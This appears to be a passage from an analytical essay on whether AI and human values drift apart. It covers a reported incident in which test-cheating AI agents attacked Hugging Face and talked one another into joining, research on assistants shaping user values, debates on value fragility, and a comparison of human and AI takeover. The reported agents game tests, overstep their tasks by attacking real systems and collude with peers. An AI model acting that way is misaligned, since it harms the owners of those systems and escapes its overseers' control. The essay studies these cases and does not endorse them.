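None of these cases shows that an agent's values had changed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems when run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A nurse who cuts corners only on unsupervised nights may likewise have had the same values all along. The rise in misbehaviour during training is better evidence of a lasting change, but there too OpenAI measured only the model's behaviour.

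### Agents influencing agents

Other AIs could in principle do for an AI what Ana does for Ben. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined how the agents in the Hugging Face attack affected one another. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack's main phase, over 90% joined quickly. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

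Some messages clearly changed what an agent did. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents recruited others that had little time left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would help the rest.

Some agents tried to correct the others. OpenAI describes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part, others that talked a peer out of emailing a stranger under false pretences, and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data. But these objections didn't stop the attack, and most agents on the board went along with it.

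The group's customs also changed faster than a hospital ward's could. After one agent set up a personal mailbox for replies, the idea was spreading to others within about eight hours. About an hour after an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic codes, although at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. A custom that spreads within hours may be well established before any person has read about it.

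It is harder to say how much of the attack was due to influence. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so some might have made the same choice on their own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the message board. Agents that went looking for a way to cheat were also more likely to find the board. A fair test would give agents the same tasks and let only half of them read the messages. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on an AI model to read the records. That model made mistakes, and copies of it had taken part in the attack.

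Copies of one model are poorly placed to correct each other. A person can get a second opinion from someone who learned by a different rule, but an agent that asks a copy of itself is likely to get the same mistake back and become more confident in it.

### People moving towards the AI

The gap between Ana and her AI can also shrink because Ana's views change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In another experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy.

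The paper itself, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. A person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. Another point represents the values that would serve that person best in present conditions, and it keeps moving. At each step, people move a little towards the best values, towards their neighbours' values, and in a random direction. They also move towards the assistant's picture of their values, which is always somewhat out of date. Leaving out the neighbours and the random movement, the default settings give:

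*change in values = 0.05 × (best values − values) + pull × (picture − values)*

*change in picture = 0.1 × (values − picture)*

The paper calls the pull "alignment strength", on the assumption that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, when it acts consistently on its picture of them. Alignment strength doesn't measure how good the assistant's own values are.

The equations imply that an assistant with a fixed pull keeps drawing people back towards their earlier values. In the second column of the table, the best values are assumed to move steadily by 0.002 units per step, and in the third, to jump once and then stay still.

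| Assistant's pull | How far people lag behind the best values | Steps to cover half the distance after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 80 |

In one simulation with a very large jump, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new best values. The researchers call this value lock-in, although under these equations people's values are still moving, just extremely slowly. Everyone would eventually reach the new best values if conditions stayed still, but people never catch up if conditions keep changing.

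The simulated people kept using their outdated assistants because their use depended only on how well the assistant matched their own values, and the two still matched after falling behind together. Flattery would make this worse by hiding any mismatch that did appear. The researchers also tried letting the best values depend partly on what people already valued, as laws and customs do. A strong pull then slowed both the whole society's change and each person's adaptation to it.

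Recovery was faster when the pull weakened for people who had fallen behind, and faster still when the assistant also updated its picture of them more quickly. But this remedy requires something to judge which values suit present conditions, and the answer is built into the simulation. The simulation also defines falling behind as a loss. If Ana's hospital began to reward nurses for neglecting difficult patients, an assistant that kept reminding her of her old values would help her patients. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

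In the main version, each assistant pulls its user towards that user's own past, so Ana and Ben would stay as different as they were. In an extension, developers give every assistant the same written values. Everyone moves towards those values, even if people have little influence on each other, and smaller communities lose some of what made them distinct. The gap between Ana's values and her AI's could then shrink every year without anyone correcting the AI.

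## Whether human values would also diverge under reflection and great power

Suppose Ana and Ben could each think for a million years, settle every conflict among their own values, and then rearrange the world however they liked. They disagree about very little today, but either might create a world that the other thought worthless. If so, the difference between their values could be as dangerous as the difference between Ana's values and her AI's, and people may have been safe from one another mainly because nobody has ever had that much power.

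This worry rests on value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for values slightly different from a person's own would be worth little by that person's standards. Yudkowsky illustrates it with single omissions that he thinks would ruin everything else. Beings who never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. Beings who didn't care about contact with reality might spend eternity in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. Carlsmith discusses these examples in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) and notes that Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though almost any small error would do as much damage. Katja Grace has pointed out that the examples are quite specific errors. Making someone incapable of boredom is a bigger change than making her slightly more patient.

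### Why similar goals can come apart

The statistical argument for value fragility starts from the fact that even when two measures are correlated, the highest scorer on one is rarely the highest scorer on the other. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, finds the same pattern in research on happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Two people with slightly different ideas of happiness could agree on 99.9% of questions, such as whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and might never notice the difference until someone asked them to compare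 Costa Rica with Finland.

However, an imperfect correlation between two measures of value isn't enough to make a future that is best by one measure worthless by the other. Suppose both measures follow bell curves, their correlation is 0.9, and someone picks the option that scores highest on the first measure out of a million. That option will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the first measure and 4.4 on the second. It probably isn't the best option by the second measure, but it is still excellent.

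Value fragility holds only if the correlation between two goals fails among extreme options. This failure is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In Carlsmith's version, two goals agree across the options people normally choose from, but a very powerful agent searches a far larger range, where the goals may be unrelated. If so, the best option by one goal is no better than a random one by the other, and most people would see little value in a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation would fail.

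Alexander also doubts that arm strength is the right comparison for morality, and offers a train map instead. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the red and green lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers there can take either. Beyond it, one line goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Everyday morality is like the shared stretch, since utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. With unlimited power, Alexander jokes, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would sing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Each side would find the other's universe abominable. Arm strength and grip strength don't diverge that far, since someone with the strongest arms still has a good grip.

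Moral principles that usually agree can also conflict within one person. Alexander says his own idea of morality is to follow all of them at once, so he would be unhappy with an outcome that took only one of them to its extreme.

How much a person loses when goals separate depends on how her values fit together. As an illustration, suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness and variety, and Ana judges the result like this:

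*value = happiness^0.9 × variety^0.1*

Ana would choose 90 units of happiness and 10 of variety, which scores 72. An AI that cares only about happiness would choose 100 and 0, which she scores at zero, even though her formula gives happiness far more weight than variety. If her formula were instead *0.9 × happiness + 0.1 × variety*, the AI's choice would also be the best one for her. Value fragility is therefore more plausible for people who need several things at once than for people who would accept less of one thing in exchange for more of another. Even with the first formula, an AI that gave variety just one unit would score 63, or 87% of Ana's best.

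### Turning the argument on people

Carlsmith asks which part of this reasoning applies only to AIs. The premises are that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values ruins the future, and that something will optimise the future that strongly. Yudkowsky expects the second unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate to prevent it. Neither premise depends on whether the optimiser is an AI or a human. If people's values also differ slightly, most people who optimised the future that strongly would ruin it by one another's standards.

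People's values differ in ways that would matter if they had great power. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome endlessly repeated bliss or life inside an experience machine, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups tend to think alike and move in the same circles, and on Ana's ward both would want to relieve a patient's pain. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith also imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions over exactly which kind of pleasure is best.

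A classical utilitarian would lose more than a negative utilitarian if the other's values prevailed. An empty universe has no value to a classical utilitarian, but a negative utilitarian would have little to object to in a universe of pure bliss, because it contains no suffering. They would find a universe full of paperclips equally acceptable if nothing in it could suffer. Value fragility is therefore a much weaker claim about people who mainly want to prevent something than about people who want to create something particular.

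Selfishness can also set people against each other even if their minds work the same way. If Ana wants above all for her own child to flourish and Ben wants the same for his, they have the same psychology but different goals. With unlimited power, either might leave the other's child with nothing.

Yudkowsky argues that reflection constrains beliefs more tightly than values, which weakens the hope a defender of his might have that people would agree if they thought for long enough. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of values. He thinks that choice has "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning sets of values that an agent would no longer want to change after examining them. Suppose Ana is torn between loyalty to her child and fairness to strangers. She could give up some loyalty or decide that fairness has limits, and either result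 could be consistent with itself and with all the facts.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects the first human-level AIs to have many motives that are only partly connected. He thinks their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve conflicts among those motives. Carlsmith points out that this is also a fair description of people.

Taken far enough, these premises would lead Ana to fear her own value drift as much as anyone else's. Reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion could change her slightly, so she could safely trust only herself at this exact moment to rule. Carlsmith uses the phrase "an even deeper atheism" for this refusal to trust anyone else with the future, including one's own later self.

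He doesn't hold this view and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways, and that a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips if they had complete control. He is also wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by how much we would like the universe they would create as an all-powerful dictator. Ana, for example, works with Ben without knowing, or needing to know, what he would do with the galaxies.

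One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if more agents with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. The reader would have a larger share of power in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but doubted that life would be better there. This is a good reply to the idea that any difference in values is a threat. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which is about what one agent would do without opposition, because none of the 8 billion people is in that position.

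### Whether reflection would bring people together

Philosophers have also debated convergence outside discussions of AI. Michael Smith claims in *The Moral Problem* that we can have some confidence that fully rational people would end up with the same desires. He also claims that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if this convergence would occur, so his theory depends on it. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith doesn't adequately justify either claim.

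A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which people can justify by thought alone. It argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence among perfectly coherent desires as among perfectly coherent a priori beliefs. How much this comparison supports Smith depends on the kind of a priori belief. People converge on arithmetic because they can check each other's calculations, but many philosophical questions are also a priori, and philosophers have disagreed about some of them for centuries.

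Disagreement can also be evidence against convergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Their disagreement alone doesn't establish this, because one of them may be misinformed. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias present empirical evidence that some ethical disagreements are fundamental, meaning that they persist between people when neither is less informed or reasons less well than the other. If they are right, giving everyone the facts wouldn't be enough to produce agreement. But real studies can only approximate ideal conditions, so a defender of Smith can always reply that the participants needed to think longer.

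Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people are most of the way to convergence, even though they already agree about a great deal. People with very different ultimate goals all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to choose between goals that conflict. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government demanded it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

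Forethought also points out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, and compares it to a walk. Two people who start from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but that doesn't show that they will be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that reflection has no shared destination. If everyone were walking towards the same city, more walking would bring them closer together.

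Whether human values would converge under reflection depends partly on whether moral realists are right that moral questions have objective answers. Forethought considers convergence on the right values more likely if realism is true, but far from certain. The correct morality might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. Suppose Ana suspected that after a thousand years of thought she would see no reason to favour her own child over any other. She might reasonably decide not to follow that future self's advice.

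Forethought thinks that if realism is false, people who reflect would still face too many open choices to converge. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how much inconsistency to tolerate. AI advisers could help, but they might push people further apart if companies trained them differently.

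People may still have an advantage over AIs here, because their brains reward many of the same things. In a related online discussion, one commenter gave this reason for estimating a 70% chance that most people would end up "quite close" after very long reflection. The commenter also guessed that after a single day of thought, the person they were addressing would judge possible futures more like the AI model Claude Opus 4 than like most people. These guesses illustrate how the comparison could change with longer reflection. A model trained on human writing might agree with Ana about everything that people have written about, but later disagree with her on questions that only her own reactions could answer.

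### Values that include other people

Several readers of Carlsmith's essay replied that his argument misses an overlap in people's values, which exists because people care about what others want. If Ana wants Ben to have a life he thinks is good, her ideal world leaves room for his values, including ones she doesn't share or has never heard of. One reader said that two goals can't diverge if one refers to the other. In the earlier illustration, an AI that cared even slightly about Ana's wishes might set aside the unit of variety that gives her most of what she wants. The same reader admitted that this concern might not survive reflection, and thought that whether it did would depend on choosing the right person.

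Another reader pointed to the roughly 1% of people who lack the motive and follow norms only while it benefits them. The reader thought these people already do considerable damage, and dreaded a world in which they made up 90% of the population. The person who had raised the point about population growth was less worried, arguing that most trade already runs on self-interest and that even a completely selfish baker has good reasons to sell bread honestly, since cheats lose customers and may go to prison.

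Both could be right about ordinary life, but self-interest keeps the baker honest only while customers can leave and courts can punish him. If he ruled the world, his honesty would depend entirely on whether he cared about other people. The disagreement therefore matters most for the most powerful agents.

Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though nearly all people share a moral starting point. In an older essay, he suggests that even a psychopath shares it if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them care about others. He allows that some might refuse. Even a psychopath who would take the pill if fully informed could be dangerous as a ruler, because without concern for others they might never ask for it.

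Developers could also try to give AIs motives like these. Similarly, some hope that people's selfish desires will eventually be satisfied, leaving them free to help others. Carlsmith asks why, if this would make people safer, someone couldn't design an AI whose desires are also easy to satisfy.

### Dividing power

Carlsmith thinks much of the apparent danger depends on assuming that a single agent has complete control. Laws, checks and balances, and other people's ability to resist prevent Ben from becoming a dictator, so his neighbours don't need to know how he would act as one.

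In the earlier illustration, even a small share of power helps Ana a lot. If the AI controls all 100 units, her score is zero. If it controls 99 and she controls one, she can use hers for variety and get 87% of her best result. A large difference in values could therefore be safer for her if she keeps some power than a small difference if she keeps none. One unit helps her this much because she also benefits from the happiness that the AI creates with its share. If she valued only a kind of happiness that the AI would never produce, and valued it in proportion to its amount, controlling 1% of the resources would get her only 1% of what she wanted.

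People who keep some power can also trade. Forethought imagines that most people would be satisfied with a comfortable, recognisably human utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. A deal would be much harder if both groups wanted all the galaxies. If few kinds of future are very good, Forethought considers this sort of compromise the most likely way to reach one, but only in the right conditions. William MacAskill, one of its authors, estimates that a future in which humanity survives will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value on average.

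If everyone's values would converge on the right ones, dividing power would matter much less, because a dictator with time to think would discover the best future and want to create it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of Forethought's essay held roughly this view. Anyone who doubts convergence, as Forethought does, has a stronger reason to want power divided, whoever holds it.

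Dividing power helps Ana only if she or agents who care about her hold some of it. Carlsmith gives the example of a world shared by several AIs, one making paperclips, another staples and another drawing pins. They might bargain peacefully and still leave people with nothing. He also thinks AI could upset the balances of power that people depend on, so calling this a problem of power rather than values does not make it easier to solve.

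### A human ruler or an AI ruler

A human who took over the world would not obviously be a better ruler than an AI that did. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI ruler would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and that life still does when they can get away with it. Developers, by contrast, can monitor an AI throughout training and try to reward only good behaviour. He considered the AI models of early 2025 kinder and more honest than most people.

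But the agents that seize power are unlikely to be typical. Davidson thinks our guesses about future AIs' values should span a wider range than people's values do, so the AIs that seize power could be worse than the people who do, even if AIs are better on average. Suppose people's moral quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs' averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and only agents below −1 would take over. The AIs that take over would then average about −2.1, compared with −1.5 for the people who do.

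Davidson doubts that a single cutoff like this is realistic. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and other people's freedom than on what it would do afterwards, so an AI that took over might still have fairly good aims. A person who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks an AI is less likely to be. But someone who already had everything would have fewer reasons to mistreat people.

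One LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. Davidson's evidence about kind and honest models has also become weaker. He warned that future AIs would train mostly on automated tasks, which reward results rather than kindness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later, mostly to cheat on a test, behaved much as one would expect from his warning.

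Absolute power might also change a ruler who started with good values. Another of Carlsmith's readers didn't trust even their present self with such power, and knew of no safe way to reflect except among people of roughly equal power. If Ana had absolute power, she would lose most of the correction that has kept her values close to other people's. Ben could still tell her that she was wrong, but she could dismiss him, and the people who stayed would have an incentive to agree with her.
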